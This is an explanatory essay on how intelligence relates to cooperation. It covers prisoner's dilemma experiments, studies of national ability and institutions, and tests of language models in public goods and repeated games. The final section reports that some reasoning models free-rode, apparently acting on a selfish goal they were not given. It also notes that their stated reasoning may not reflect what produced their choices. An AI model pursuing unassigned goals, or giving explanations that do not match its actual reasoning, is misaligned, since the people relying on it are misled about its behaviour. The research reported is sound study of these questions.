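Scoring accounts for some of the remaining gap, because a contract one step away from the Pareto frontier counts as inefficient, just as a terrible one does. The same 154 deals in *Mind or Message?* kept 79.5% of the joint value, although only one was Pareto-optimal. But 79.5% is a weak result, because a random acceptable contract would have kept about 76%. A similarly crude policy in the supply negotiation, ordering 60 units whatever the demand, would capture about 73% on average. Above these baselines, the supply agents captured over four fifths of the value still available, compared with about 15% for the agents with five issues, so scoring can't be the main reason for the difference.

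## Intelligence and cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Many agreements can't be enforced in court, and the parties keep them only because they would lose more later than they would gain now by breaking them. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is the standard way to study this problem in the laboratory. The players' intelligence may affect whether a group settles into cooperation or defection.

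### Sorting players by test score

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) looked for an effect of intelligence on cooperation in 792 people, mostly students at the University of Warwick. The *Journal of Political Economy* published their paper, *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, in 2019. On the first day, participants took a Raven test of 30 puzzles, with 30 seconds for each, and filled in a personality questionnaire. Two days later they returned to play games for money.

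In the main treatment, participants with Raven scores in the top half went to one session and those in the bottom half to another. Other treatments sorted people by agreeableness or conscientiousness, or mixed them so that every session had similar scores. Participants were not told the basis for the sorting, and when the experimenters asked roughly 100 of them afterwards, only one or two guessed that it was intelligence.

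In each session, a computer paired the players randomly and anonymously. After each round it drew a random number to decide whether the game went on, and when a game ended everyone got a new partner. Most sessions lasted 45 minutes. Partners couldn't talk, so they could reach an understanding only through their moves. The table shows what a player earned in each round, in units worth 0.4 pence.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
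|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 48 | 12 |
| **Player defects** | 50 | 25 |

### When cooperating pays

These payoffs make cooperation easier to sustain than in the earlier example. If both players again punish a defection by defecting permanently, a player who defects first gains 2 units now and loses 23 in every later round. With a continuation probability of δ, the expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so cooperation holds as long as 23δ/(1 − δ) is at least 2. This requires a δ of at least 0.08, whereas the earlier example required a δ above 0.5.

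A player also has to consider that a new partner may defect every time, whatever happens. At a continuation probability of 0.75, a player can expect these totals over a whole game:

| | Partner cooperates, but retaliates for good | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player does the same as the retaliator** | 192 | 87 |
| **Player always defects** | 125 | 100 |

Starting with cooperation gains 67 units against a retaliator and loses 13 against a constant defector, so it is worthwhile if the chance of meeting a retaliator is above 13/(13 + 67), or about 16%. At a continuation probability of 0.5, a game lasts only two rounds on average. The loss is still 13 units, but the gain falls to 21, so the chance of meeting a retaliator must be above about 38%.

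### High scorers kept cooperating and low scorers did not

With a continuation probability of 0.75, the high-scoring and low-scoring sessions had similar cooperation rates over the first five games. The rates then gradually diverged, until the high scorers cooperated 80% to 90% of the time and the low scorers about 40%.

Proto and colleagues also estimated each player's strategy in the last five games. They found that 4% of the high scorers always defected, compared with 44% of the low scorers. Given those strategies, a high scorer could expect 46.3 units a round and a low scorer 33.0. Mutual defection pays 25 and mutual cooperation 48, so the high-scoring groups captured about 92% of the surplus available from cooperation and the low-scoring groups about 35%.

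Part of that gap comes from practice, because high scorers decided faster and so played more games in the same time. When the groups are compared after equal experience, the high scorers' share of the surplus falls to about 65%, still well above the low scorers' 37%.

The low scorers who always defected also reduced their own earnings. More than half of the people in their sessions were playing some kind of conditional cooperation, far above the 16% needed to make cooperating this way worthwhile. A constant defector who switched would have earned about 36.4 units a round instead of 29.0, so these groups were not in an equilibrium where distrust was the sensible response. However, each player saw only their own partners' moves, and someone who had met three defectors in a row could not know how common cooperators were.

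At a continuation probability of 0.5, most of the difference between the groups disappeared. Cooperation fell from about half to very low levels in all the low-scoring sessions. It also fell or stayed flat in three of the four high-scoring sessions, but rose in the fourth. Proto and colleagues treat that session as an anomaly and describe the two groups as similar without it, but this excludes one of only four high-scoring sessions.

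The strategy estimates suggest why a group could move toward either cooperation or defection. In the last five games, about 40% of the high scorers were conditional cooperators, close to the break-even share of 38%, so cooperating and defecting earned them nearly the same. Among the low scorers the share was 23%, which made defecting the better choice, and 77% of them defected. Ability had much less room to affect play when games were expected to be short.

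High scorers don't seem to cooperate simply because they are nicer. When the experimenters asked players whether they cooperated because it was right or because it felt good, high and low scorers gave similar answers.

### Games with nothing to gain by deviating

After seeing the prisoner's dilemma results, Proto and colleagues hypothesized more specifically that intelligence matters when a player must pass up a small gain now to avoid a larger loss later. They chose three more games to test this, all with a continuation probability of 0.75.

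In the stag hunt, two players who both choose "stag" get 48 each. A player who chooses "hare" gets 25 whatever the partner does, and a player who chooses stag alone gets nothing. Switching to hare when the partner chooses stag immediately lowers a player's payoff from 48 to 25, so there is no temptation to do it. Both groups soon reached the outcome where each player gets 48 and stayed there.

In the battle of the sexes, one player gets 48 and the other 25 if they choose different actions, and both get nothing if they choose the same one. The natural solution is to take turns getting the better payoff, but the players are strangers and have to work this out without speaking. High scorers took turns more often than low scorers, by over ten percentage points, but the two groups coordinated about equally well and earned about the same overall. Once a pair had started alternating, players in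 both groups mostly kept to it.

The last game changed the battle of the sexes so that both players could compromise and get 48 each, but either could take 52 and leave the other with 12. With that temptation, the gap returned, as compromise became more common among high scorers and less common among low scorers.

The results fit the hypothesis, although the games differ less clearly than it implies. Players in the stag hunt abandoned a successful partnership in only 0.8% of cases, so ability had little room to matter there. The rate was 2.5% in the prisoner's dilemma and 7.4% in the compromise game. Lower scorers were estimated to make more of these errors in all four games. The estimates for the stag hunt and the battle of the sexes are too imprecise to show that the effect is smaller there than in the prisoner's dilemma.

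### How small lapses add up

The most informative difference between the groups was in how players acted after a round in which both had cooperated. Nearly everyone cooperated again, but low scorers defected a little more often. Proto and colleagues count these defections as errors, because they don't fit any of the strategies they found players using. They compare them to what psychologists call goal neglect, in which people fail to apply a rule they know and can even recite. Goal neglect is more common in people with lower test scores.

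Small differences in how often players lapse add up over repeated rounds. As a rough example, suppose two players both cooperate in the first round of a four-round game. If each lapses 1% of the time after mutual cooperation, they finish the game without a lapse 94% of the time. If each lapses 5% of the time, that falls to 74%. A player who has just been let down may also open the next game by defecting against a new partner.

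If anything, high scorers were quicker to punish a defection, which gave their partners a reason not to defect again. They also chose cooperation faster than defection, as if cooperating had become a habit and breaking it took thought. Low scorers took about the same time to choose either.

Some lapses may have been gambles. A player who suspects that the partner will forgive a single defection can defect to collect 2 extra units, and defecting against someone who always cooperates earns more every time. Gambles and lapses look the same in the record of moves. But gambling would have been a poor idea in these sessions, because most cooperators retaliated.

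### Mixing high and low scorers

Low scorers did much better in sessions with the full range of scores than in sessions with only low scorers. Over the first 12 games, players in the low-scoring Warwick sessions cooperated about 14 percentage points less than those in the mixed sessions and earned about 3.5 units less per round. The high-scoring sessions did not differ significantly from the mixed ones. Within the mixed sessions, the upper half cooperated more and earned more at first, but the two halves' earnings converged, so there is no sign that higher scorers exploited lower scorers.

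Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, repeated the comparison with 214 people in Heidelberg, using the same payoffs and a continuation probability of 0.75. Low scorers again ended up cooperating less when they played only with each other, and test scores again did not predict the first move. The replication was in a different country but by the same team.

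In the first 20 games at Heidelberg, people in high-scoring sessions earned about 2.5 units a round more than people in mixed sessions, and people in low-scoring sessions earned about 5.6 units less. Moving everyone from sorted to mixed sessions would therefore have raised average earnings by about 1.5 units a round. After the twentieth game, high scorers no longer earned significantly more in separate sessions than in mixed ones, but low scorers still lost as much from being separated.

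The same pool of students therefore created more surplus when the experimenters spread the high scorers across groups. This resembles the negotiation studies in which one side's skill benefited the other, except that here the skilled players gave something up.

### Why errors breed harsher strategies

Proto and colleagues separated two kinds of mistake in the Heidelberg data. An error in action is choosing a move that the player's own strategy doesn't call for, perhaps from inattention. An error in transition is losing track of where the game stands, such as forgetting that the partner has just defected and that it is time to retaliate. The table gives their estimates for both, along with how often constant defection best fitted a player's moves over a block of five games.

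| Players | Errors in action | Errors in transition | Constant defection fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers, sorted | 2.8% | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| High scorers, mixed | 3.3% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| Low scorers, mixed | 4.2% | 2.0% | 13.4% |
| Low scorers, sorted | 7.1% | 2.7% | 29.0% |

In mixed sessions, low scorers made fewer errors in action and were less than half as likely to look like constant defectors.

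Proto and colleagues explain the link between errors and defection with a model of a population whose members gradually switch to whichever strategy earns the most against the rest of the population. They rank strategies by harshness. Always defecting is the harshest, followed by grim trigger, which cooperates until the partner defects and then always defects. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, is milder, and always cooperating is the mildest. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat earn the same without errors, but their earnings differ with errors because one mistake can permanently end cooperation between grim trigger players, while tit-for-tat players can recover.

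As errors become more common, harsher strategies take over from a wider range of initial strategy mixes. Always defecting is the best reply to itself at any error rate, but conditional cooperation earns less as errors disrupt it more often. Suppose that grim trigger players mistakenly defect in some share of the rounds in which they mean to cooperate, and make no other errors. At the experiment's payoffs, the minimum chance of meeting another grim trigger player that makes cooperating worthwhile rises from 16% with no errors to about 23% at an error rate of 5% and 30% at 10%. If a quarter of a group started out playing grim trigger, cooperating would be worthwhile at the 5% rate but not at the 10% rate.

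Players made fewer errors as they gained experience, but early errors could already have pushed a group towards defection. In the sessions that grouped low-scoring players together, constant defection fell from just over 40% of play to a little above 20%. The model predicts that forgiving strategies instead become more common as the continuation probability approaches 1.

The high scorers also behaved differently in mixed sessions, where they were less likely to resume cooperating after a partner's lone defection than they were among other high scorers. More able players may become less forgiving when they meet less reliable partners, which would make an accidental defection more harmful to both players.

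How players respond to an error seems to depend on its source. In experiments by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, the experimenters themselves sometimes reversed a player's chosen move, and players became more lenient and forgiving. Proto and colleagues suggest that people see no point in punishing a partner for a mistake the partner could not have avoided. Real agreements involve both avoidable and unavoidable errors, and a buyer who receives a late shipment may not know whether the supplier was careless or a storm closed the port.

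### Truck drivers who trusted more

Students are a narrow group, and these games all gave players several rounds to build trust. *Cognitive Skills Explain Economic Preferences, Strategic Behavior, and Job Attachment among Truckers* (Burks, Carpenter and colleagues, 2008; journal version 2009) used a one-off game with 1,066 trainee drivers at an American trucking company.

Both players started with $5. The first could send the other all $5 or nothing, and the second then chose how much to send back. The experimenters doubled whatever either player sent. If both sent $5, each finished with $10, and if neither sent anything, each kept $5. A second player who cares only about their own earnings would return nothing, and a first player who expects this would send nothing.

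Of the trainees, 67% sent the $5, and those with higher scores on a Raven test were more likely to send it. As second movers, higher-scoring trainees returned more to people who had trusted them and less to people who hadn't. They also predicted others' behaviour better, except that they underestimated how much people would return after receiving nothing.

Higher scorers might send $5 because they expect a better return or are more willing to take a calculated risk. Burks and colleagues adjusted for both, and the relationship between scores and sending the money remained. This is somewhat at odds with the Warwick and Heidelberg results, where scores didn't predict the opening move. But the truckers were a different population, and the first mover in their game knew that the partner would see the $5 before deciding, so cooperation was more likely to be returned than when both players move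 at once.

### Knowing the other side's score

The Warwick and Heidelberg players didn't know how intelligent their partners were. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players both their own and their partner's intelligence scores, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell. More intelligent players trusted lower-scoring partners less. In a version of the battle of the sexes with fairly equal payoffs, disclosure also disrupted coordination, because the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they liked best.

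Knowing the general level of a group may be harmless. In two early sessions at Warwick, Proto and colleagues told participants their own Raven score and the session's average, and cooperation was similar to that in other sessions. Learning that a particular partner is weaker seems to be what harms cooperation. People who deal with each other for years usually form a view of each other's competence, so the gains that low scorers made in anonymous mixed groups may be smaller outside the laboratory. The disclosure result is the main evidence against assuming that adding an able party always improves a long-running agreement.

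### What sorting can show about cause

Experimenters can't randomly assign intelligence, so the high-scoring sessions differed from the low-scoring ones in Raven scores and in anything that goes along with them, such as schooling, numeracy or familiarity with abstract games. Proto and colleagues found no significant differences in personality or cultural background between the groups in their main treatment, for which they recruited almost no economists. The Raven score still predicted lapses after they adjusted for personality, risk aversion, age and sex. These results make an effect of reasoning ability more likely but can't exclude the effect of an unmeasured trait.

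The comparison between sorted and mixed sessions is stronger evidence about a different cause, the other players in the session. People with the same low score could end up in either kind of session, and those in sorted sessions cooperated less. In Heidelberg, the two kinds of session were also indistinguishable in the first round, before partners could influence anyone. So it is reasonable to say that playing with high scorers caused low scorers to cooperate more, though the experiment can't isolate which of the high scorers' qualities was responsible.

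Sorting by personality gave weaker or less expected results. Groups high in agreeableness initially cooperated about ten percentage points more than groups low in it, but the difference faded. Groups high in conscientiousness cooperated over 15 points less than groups low in it, apparently because conscientious people are also cautious and cooperating exposes them to a partner's defection. The conscientiousness groups also differed in other ways, and one session of highly conscientious participants with unusually low cooperation accounts for some of the gap. If the result holds, conscientious groups can lose a good deal of the surplus available from cooperation.

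These experiments have fewer independent observations than participants because players in a session influence one another. A few early defections can lower cooperation throughout a session. The Warwick comparison of high and low scorers involved 130 people but only eight sessions, and the unusual session at a continuation probability of 0.5 shows how much one session can differ from the others. The Heidelberg estimates of cooperation and earnings account for this influence within sessions, and the low scorers' disadvantage remains clearly significant.

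## Average ability of groups and nations

Low scorers at Warwick and Heidelberg cooperated more when they played with high scorers, so their earnings depended partly on other people's ability. Garett Jones, an economist at George Mason University, makes the much broader claim that a group's average ability matters more to the group than a person's own ability matters to that person, because cooperation depends on everyone.

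Jones started from a puzzle about incomes. One additional IQ point is associated with about 1% higher wages when he compares people, but about 6% more output per person when he compares countries, according to an early summary of his work quoted by the economics website Econlib (2007). Over ten points, that is a difference of about 10% in wages between people and 79% in output per person between countries. Jones calls this the paradox of IQ, according to a review of his book *Hive Mind* on the blog Slate Star Codex.

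In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, a trait can lower its owner's score while raising the group's. Suppose A and B each cooperate at random half the time, so each averages 2.25 points a round. If only A starts cooperating 60% of the time, A's average falls to 2.10 and B's rises to 2.60. If both do, each averages 2.44. A study of individuals would find that the extra cooperation lowers its owner's average by 0.15 points, while a study of groups would find that it raises everyone's by 0.19. In a repeated game the partner may return the cooperation, which would reduce the owner's loss.

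### Universities with higher test scores

Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, pooled 36 repeated prisoner's dilemma studies run at US universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every 100 points on their school's average SAT score. Jones wrote on Econlib that he collected every such study he could find and recorded details such as whether the school was private and whether the students earned cash.

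In *Is intelligence at the root of cooperation?*, Collins quotes the common intuition that intelligence should help defectors more than cooperators because defection takes trickery, and cites Jones's finding against it.

But universities differ in more than SAT scores. A reader of the 2007 Econlib post pointed out that selective universities also choose applicants for their grades and club memberships, both of which may reflect cooperativeness. Another reader suggested that the best universities select people who are good at following rules. Students at a prestigious university may also identify more strongly with one another and cooperate out of loyalty. The studies also span 44 years and probably differ in their payoffs, number of rounds and instructions. Jones reports that the result survived various robustness tests, but 36 studies are too few to adjust for many differences at once.

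The Warwick experiment avoids most of these objections because Proto and colleagues compared students at one university. But the gap they found depended on how long games were likely to last, so a single figure such as 5% to 8% can only be an average over the kinds of game that researchers happened to run.

### Pairs of twins and pairs of strangers

Studies of pairs test Jones's claim more directly, since each pair has its own average score and its own result. In *Cooperation and competition between twins*, Segal and Hershberger (1999) had the twins in 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs play each other in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel (2014) report the results for IQ in *Average player traits as predictors of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma*. A pair's average IQ had a correlation of 0.31 with mutual cooperation and −0.27 with mutual defection. If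 all 96 pairs were included, the 95% confidence interval around 0.31 runs from about 0.12 to 0.48.

Twins tend to have similar IQs, so we can't tell from a pair's average whether a player's own score or the partner's mattered. Twins also know each other far better than strangers do, and identical twins cooperated more than fraternal ones, so closeness mattered too. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues also summarize Terhune's 1974 experiment, which ran for 150 rounds. The correlation between a pair's average Wonderlic score and mutual cooperation was only 0.1, which was not statistically significant.

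Al-Ubaydli and colleagues then tested strangers. They paired students at George Mason University for ten rounds, and the players knew the game would end after the tenth. Mutual cooperation paid each player $1 a round and mutual defection paid 25 cents, while a lone defector got $1.50 and the partner got nothing. The students took a 45-minute Raven test after the game.

Students' own scores did not predict how often they cooperated. But when both players scored one standard deviation above average, the model predicted mutual cooperation in about 32% of rounds, compared with 22% for the whole sample. They also earned about 11% more, although this estimate was less certain. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues suggest that the link between intelligence and cooperation may appear only in pairs.

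With 83 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on mutual cooperation runs from about 1 to 19 percentage points. The interval for the effect of a student's own score on their own cooperation runs from about −2 to 8 points, so individual ability may have mattered too.

As at Warwick, test scores didn't predict players' first moves but did predict whether they kept cooperating after a round in which both players had cooperated. The finding rests on only 51 players, and the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation difference in test score ranged from 11 to 28 percentage points depending on the method. The higher score in a pair predicted mutual cooperation about as well as the average did, and the lower score predicted it somewhat less well. If cooperation depended on the weaker player, the lower score should have been the best predictor.

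### Corruption and property rights

Economists have looked for the same pattern in whole countries. In *Intelligence and Corruption*, Potrafke (2011) described corruption as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each official gains by taking bribes but everyone would be better off if none did. He proposed that more intelligent people have longer time horizons, so they give more weight to the future harm from corruption.

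He compared national IQ estimates with Transparency International's 2010 index of perceived corruption in 125 countries, reversed so that 10 means extreme corruption. The correlation was −0.63, and each additional IQ point was associated with 0.114 points less corruption. After he adjusted for continent, income, democracy, economic globalization and the origin of the legal system, that estimate fell to 0.053. The adjustment reduced the predicted gap between two countries 12 IQ points apart from about 1.4 points to 0.6. Adding average years of schooling left the estimate at 0.048, but it was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level.

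*Human Capital and National Institutional Quality* (Jones and Potrafke, 2013) relates national test scores to an index of property rights that runs from 1 to 10. It uses three IQ compilations by Richard Lynn and his co-authors, and scores that Rindermann and colleagues derived from the international school tests PISA and TIMSS. The Rindermann scores include estimates for the 5th and 95th percentiles of each population as well as the average. The table shows the change in the index associated with each additional IQ or test-score point. The estimates come from a version marked as a preliminary draft. An asterisk means that an estimate is not significant at the 5% level.

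| Measure of ability | Adjusted for continent | Also for legal origin and income | Also for years of schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQ compilation, 2002 | 0.105 | 0.047 | 0.044 |
| IQ compilation, 2006 | 0.099 | 0.041 | 0.034 |
| IQ compilation, 2010 | 0.083 | 0.030 | 0.022* |
| School tests, average | 0.078 | 0.023 | 0.018* |
| School tests, 95th percentile | 0.091 | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| School tests, 5th percentile | 0.059 | 0.015* | 0.012* |

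*Human Capital and National Institutional Quality* (2014), a later working paper, used newer IQ estimates and again found that average IQ and 95th-percentile school test scores were robust predictors of institutional quality.

The property rights index has three parts. The legal and political part, which covers corruption and political stability, comes closest to measuring whether people keep agreements. With all the adjustments, the 2002 and 2006 IQ compilations still predicted this part, but none of the three school-test measures did. The 95th percentile predicted the protection of intellectual property much more strongly, and Jones and Potrafke suggest this may drive its overall result. The school tests cover fewer countries (74 with all the adjustments, compared with 103 for the 2006 compilation), which would make a real link harder to detect.

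Jones and Potrafke take the weak results for the 5th percentile as evidence against a "weakest link" theory, in which the least able members of a population hold its institutions back. If so, institutions may depend on a skilled minority who write and run them, whereas Jones's idea is that cooperation depends on everyone. But a country's scores at the top, middle and bottom usually rise together, so it is hard to tell which group matters. Research on schooling doesn't settle the question either. *Does Education Promote Stable Property Rights?* finds that the schooling of the least educated 60% of a population is a better measure of education's effect on property rights than average years of schooling.

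The link between average ability and corruption may also depend on the legal system. University of Marburg's *New Publication in Empirical Economics* (2019) summarizes a study of 94 countries by Mohammad Reza Farzanegan, who found that higher average ability went with less corruption only where the legal system was relatively good. Thinking ahead gives an official less reason to refuse a bribe if punishment is unlikely.

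### The disputed national IQ scores

Lynn and his co-authors assembled their estimates from journal articles, international tests and samples that testing companies had gathered. Few countries have tested a representative sample, so many of the national figures come from small groups that may differ from the rest of the population in age, schooling or health. The 2002 and 2006 compilations also fill in many countries' scores from those of their neighbours, and the 2010 one does this for 18 of its 108 countries. A filled-in score contains no new information about the country, yet the regressions count it as a separate observation. Since neighbouring countries often have similar institutions, the filled-in scores could by themselves produce a correlation with property rights.

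Jones and Potrafke think the most serious criticism comes from Wicherts and his colleagues, who argued that Lynn's scores for sub-Saharan Africa are too low. Using samples of healthy people of normal social and economic status, they put the region's average at 80. Jones and Potrafke reply that such samples may make the average too high. In either case, the range of possible errors is wide, and it is widest for the countries whose institutions score lowest.

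Defenders of the compilations also point out that correcting the African scores barely changes the conclusions. When Potrafke raised every African score below 76 to 76, the adjusted estimate for corruption rose from 0.053 to 0.073, and with a minimum of 80 it rose to 0.075. Part of the rise is arithmetic, because raising the lowest scores narrows the range, so the same differences in corruption are spread over fewer points. But the reply has some force. Both analyses also adjust for continent, so an error that lowered all African scores equally would not affect the estimates.

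Another defence is that Lynn's 2010 scores correlate at 0.92 with PISA and TIMSS results. The school tests are much better data, since their organizers set rules for choosing pupils and run the tests similarly everywhere. This agreement is reassuring for countries in both datasets. It does little to support the disputed scores, though, because Jones and Potrafke's plot of the school-test data includes only three countries in sub-Saharan Africa (Botswana, Ghana and South Africa), while their plot of the 2002 IQ data includes about 25.

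### Whether institutions raise scores

Even perfectly accurate test scores would not show whether higher ability improves government or better government raises ability. A government that enforces contracts and takes few bribes can collect taxes, pay teachers and keep clinics open, and its children will do better on tests. Jones and Potrafke accept that causation may also run this way. Adams-Kane and Lim (2016), in *Institutional quality mediates the effect of human capital on economic performance*, treat government effectiveness as one cause of educational results.

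Test scores also respond to living conditions. Wicherts and his colleagues recommend better nutrition and schooling to raise scores in sub-Saharan Africa. Average scores in rich countries rose throughout the twentieth century, a trend psychologists call the Flynn effect, and genetic change is too slow to explain it. *Quality of Institutions* finds that countries with higher average IQ have better institutions, but it warns against concluding that some populations are inherently better at building them.

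Adjusting for income doesn't solve the problem. Jones and Potrafke note that it may hide part of a real effect, since higher ability could make a country richer and that wealth could then improve its institutions. A single year's income is also a rough measure of the decades of nutrition, health and schooling behind an adult's score, so the adjustment may leave much of their influence in place.

The explanation based on patience also has a weakness. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues measured their students' patience by having them choose between $10 the next day and a larger sum a week later. Patience was almost unrelated to Raven scores (a correlation of 0.07), and more patient pairs did not cooperate significantly more. This is a weak test, though, because a ten-round game requires little patience, whereas an official who refuses a bribe may wait years for the benefit.

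### From countries to bargains

If Jones is right, countries with higher average ability should have less corruption and more secure property rights. They do, which is some evidence for his claim, but the same pattern would appear if well-governed countries simply ran better schools.

None of the national studies observed people bargaining, so they can't show how much surplus was available or how much of it the parties missed. Corruption is a particularly poor guide, because a bribe is often a successful bargain between the two people who make it. Suppose a builder pays an official $10,000 for a contract that brings the builder an extra $50,000 in profit and costs taxpayers $80,000. The builder and the official both gain, while taxpayers, who had no part in the deal, bear the loss. Less corruption therefore means a country is better at preventing some agreements, which is a different skill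 from reaching efficient ones.

A pattern across countries also may not hold among the people within them. A country with a high average score could have little corruption even if its smartest officials took the most bribes, as long as its courts and newspapers caught enough of the bribery.

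## Language models in repeated dilemmas and public goods games

Jones's claim that abler groups cooperate more is hard to test on countries, because researchers can't replace a country's population with an abler one. They can do roughly that with language models. They measure how well a group of copies of one model cooperates, then repeat the experiment with a stronger model. For groups larger than two, one standard test is the public goods game, in which each player decides how much to contribute to a shared pot.

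### One round of a public goods game

Suppose seven players each have 20 tokens and can put any number of them into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all seven, regardless of who contributed. If everyone contributes all 20 tokens, the pot grows from 140 to 224 and each player gets 32. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 20.

A player who contributes one token gets back 1.6/7, or about 0.23 of a token, and so loses about 0.77. If six players contribute everything and the seventh, a free-rider, contributes nothing, all seven receive 27.4 tokens from the pot. The free-rider also keeps the original 20 and finishes with 47.4. The group's total is 212 tokens, compared with 224 if everyone contributes everything. In a single round, contributing nothing earns a player the most whatever the others do, so the only Nash equilibrium is for nobody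 to contribute. Each player then earns 12 tokens less than under full cooperation.

### Groups that could choose their own rules

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran this game for 15 rounds with seven copies of one model at a time. Before each round, every agent joined one of two groups, each with its own pot. Every agent received 20 extra tokens, but only members of one group, the sanctioning group, could spend them on each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on a punishment took three away. Each agent earned 52 tokens a round if everyone cooperated fully and 40 if everyone free-rode.

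The agents could not talk to each other. They saw what everyone had done in recent rounds, but the experimenters shuffled the labels each round so no agent could build a reputation. The last two columns show the share of the 12-token gain that each model captured, calculated from its average payoff, and how often its agents contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Reasoning model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Average payoff | Share of possible gain | Free-riding |
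|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 48.1 | 67% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 18.7 | 46.8 | 57% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 45.7 | 48% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 14.9 | 41.4 | 12% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 43.7 | 31% | 7% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 43.5 | 29% | 51% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 41.5 | 12% | 0% |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 39.8 | −1% | 69% |
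| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 | 37.0 | −25% | 30% |

All five reasoning versions contributed less than all four ordinary models. Their groups mostly earned less too, but contributions don't predict earnings well. A GPT-4o-mini group should have earned about 48.9 tokens per agent based on its contributions alone, but it earned 41.4. Punishment is the only part of the rules that destroys tokens, since it costs the sender one and the recipient three. The group using o3-mini at high effort would have earned more if nobody had contributed or punished. That result and the one for o1-preview each come from a single run because of the cost.

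People in the experiment this one is modelled on contributed 18.3 tokens on average. They used punishment more than rewards, while every model used rewards more.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sorted the models into four patterns of behavior over the 15 rounds. The four ordinary models cooperated more over time, and nearly all their agents joined the sanctioning group, although GPT-4o-mini's joined only 59% of the time. o1-mini's contributions fell to zero. o3-mini at low and medium effort hardly changed, and its agents often contributed exactly 10 tokens every round. o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort swung between cooperating and defecting.

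### Selfishness, arithmetic or the prompt

The reasoning models may have contributed less because they were more selfish, because they read the payoffs more accurately, or because of how the experimenters described the game.

The agents' written explanations give little sign that they had different goals. When choosing a group, both cooperative and defecting agents mentioned maximizing their payoff in about 94% of cases. They differed over how to do it, with cooperative agents mentioning encouraging cooperation in 92% of their contribution decisions and defecting agents in 28%. The explanations may not show what actually produced the choices, and GPT-4o classified them.

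Some reasoning models seem to have understood the payoffs better. One o1-mini agent wrote that contributing nothing was best for its own payoff in the group without sanctions, which is correct for any single round with several members. An o1-preview agent correctly worked out that if it were alone, it would keep the whole multiplied pot and should contribute everything. A Llama agent wrote that contributing 20 tokens would raise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". That is incomplete at best, because in a group of seven the contributor gets back only 4.6 of the 20 tokens and would need another 15.4 in rewards to break even. Llama's groups did well partly because every copy acted on the same doubtful argument.

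But the o3-mini agents kept contributing 10 tokens because the group had always done so, and so they passed up easy gains. Accurate arithmetic can't explain this behaviour.

The prompt stated no goal, but it included each agent's total earnings so far and its rank in past rounds. An agent that wants to climb a ranking should always contribute less than its neighbours. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues described the game as a community project instead, free-riding fell from 69% to 46% of o1-mini's choices, while Llama still contributed about 94% of its tokens. They did only one run with each of the two models, so the results can't show how much the wording matters, but the gap between the models clearly remained.

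In a later experiment, *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did state a goal, telling six models to maximize their own points. The models played four games once each: the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a three-player public goods game and a pricing game in which each seller gains by undercutting the other. All of them almost always defected except GPT-4o, the oldest, which cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game. Gemini 3 Flash defected whether or not it reasoned first.

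When the instructions are selfish, newer models follow them with or without reasoning. The reasoning models in the earlier experiment may have contributed less because they defaulted to a selfish goal they had not been given. If so, training set that default, and a different instruction might change it.

### Twenty-five models from seven companies

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, most of them for ten rounds with a known end. The models behaved similarly in games of competition and coordination, with scores for coordinating with a partner ranging from 0.62 to 0.85. But in the ten games that measured cooperation, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time.

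| Company | Smaller models, older to newer | Larger models, older to newer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini 50%, GPT-4.1 Mini 39%, GPT-5 Mini 6% | GPT-4.1 54%, GPT-5.3 23%, GPT-5.4 48% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash 8%, 2.5 Flash 29%, 3 Flash 57% | Gemini 3 Pro 56%, 3.1 Pro 36% |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 40% | Sonnet 4.5 69%, Opus 4.5 70%, Sonnet 4.6 71%, Opus 4.6 72% |

Cooperation fell with each generation of OpenAI's small models and rose with each generation of Google's. Newer models are generally more capable, so capability alone can't explain both trends.

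Affonso concludes that the company behind a model explains more of the variation in cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation. The evidence is a set of company averages and ranges, which don't separate these causes. Grouping the 25 cooperation rates by company accounts for about 40% of their variation, but seven groups would account for about a quarter by chance. Using only two groups, nine frontier models and 16 mostly cheaper ones, accounts for about 36%. Company and size therefore look about equally important. The comparison by size is also weakened because the frontier models played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, once for each combination of game and strategy, while the cheaper models also played each other.

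Reasoning seems to matter less. Affonso found that Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% of the time with reasoning and 39.8% without, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 26.5% with and 28.5% without. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated more than its ordinary V3, at 36.6% against 31.0%. None of these differences looks like the collapse that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues saw in o1-mini.

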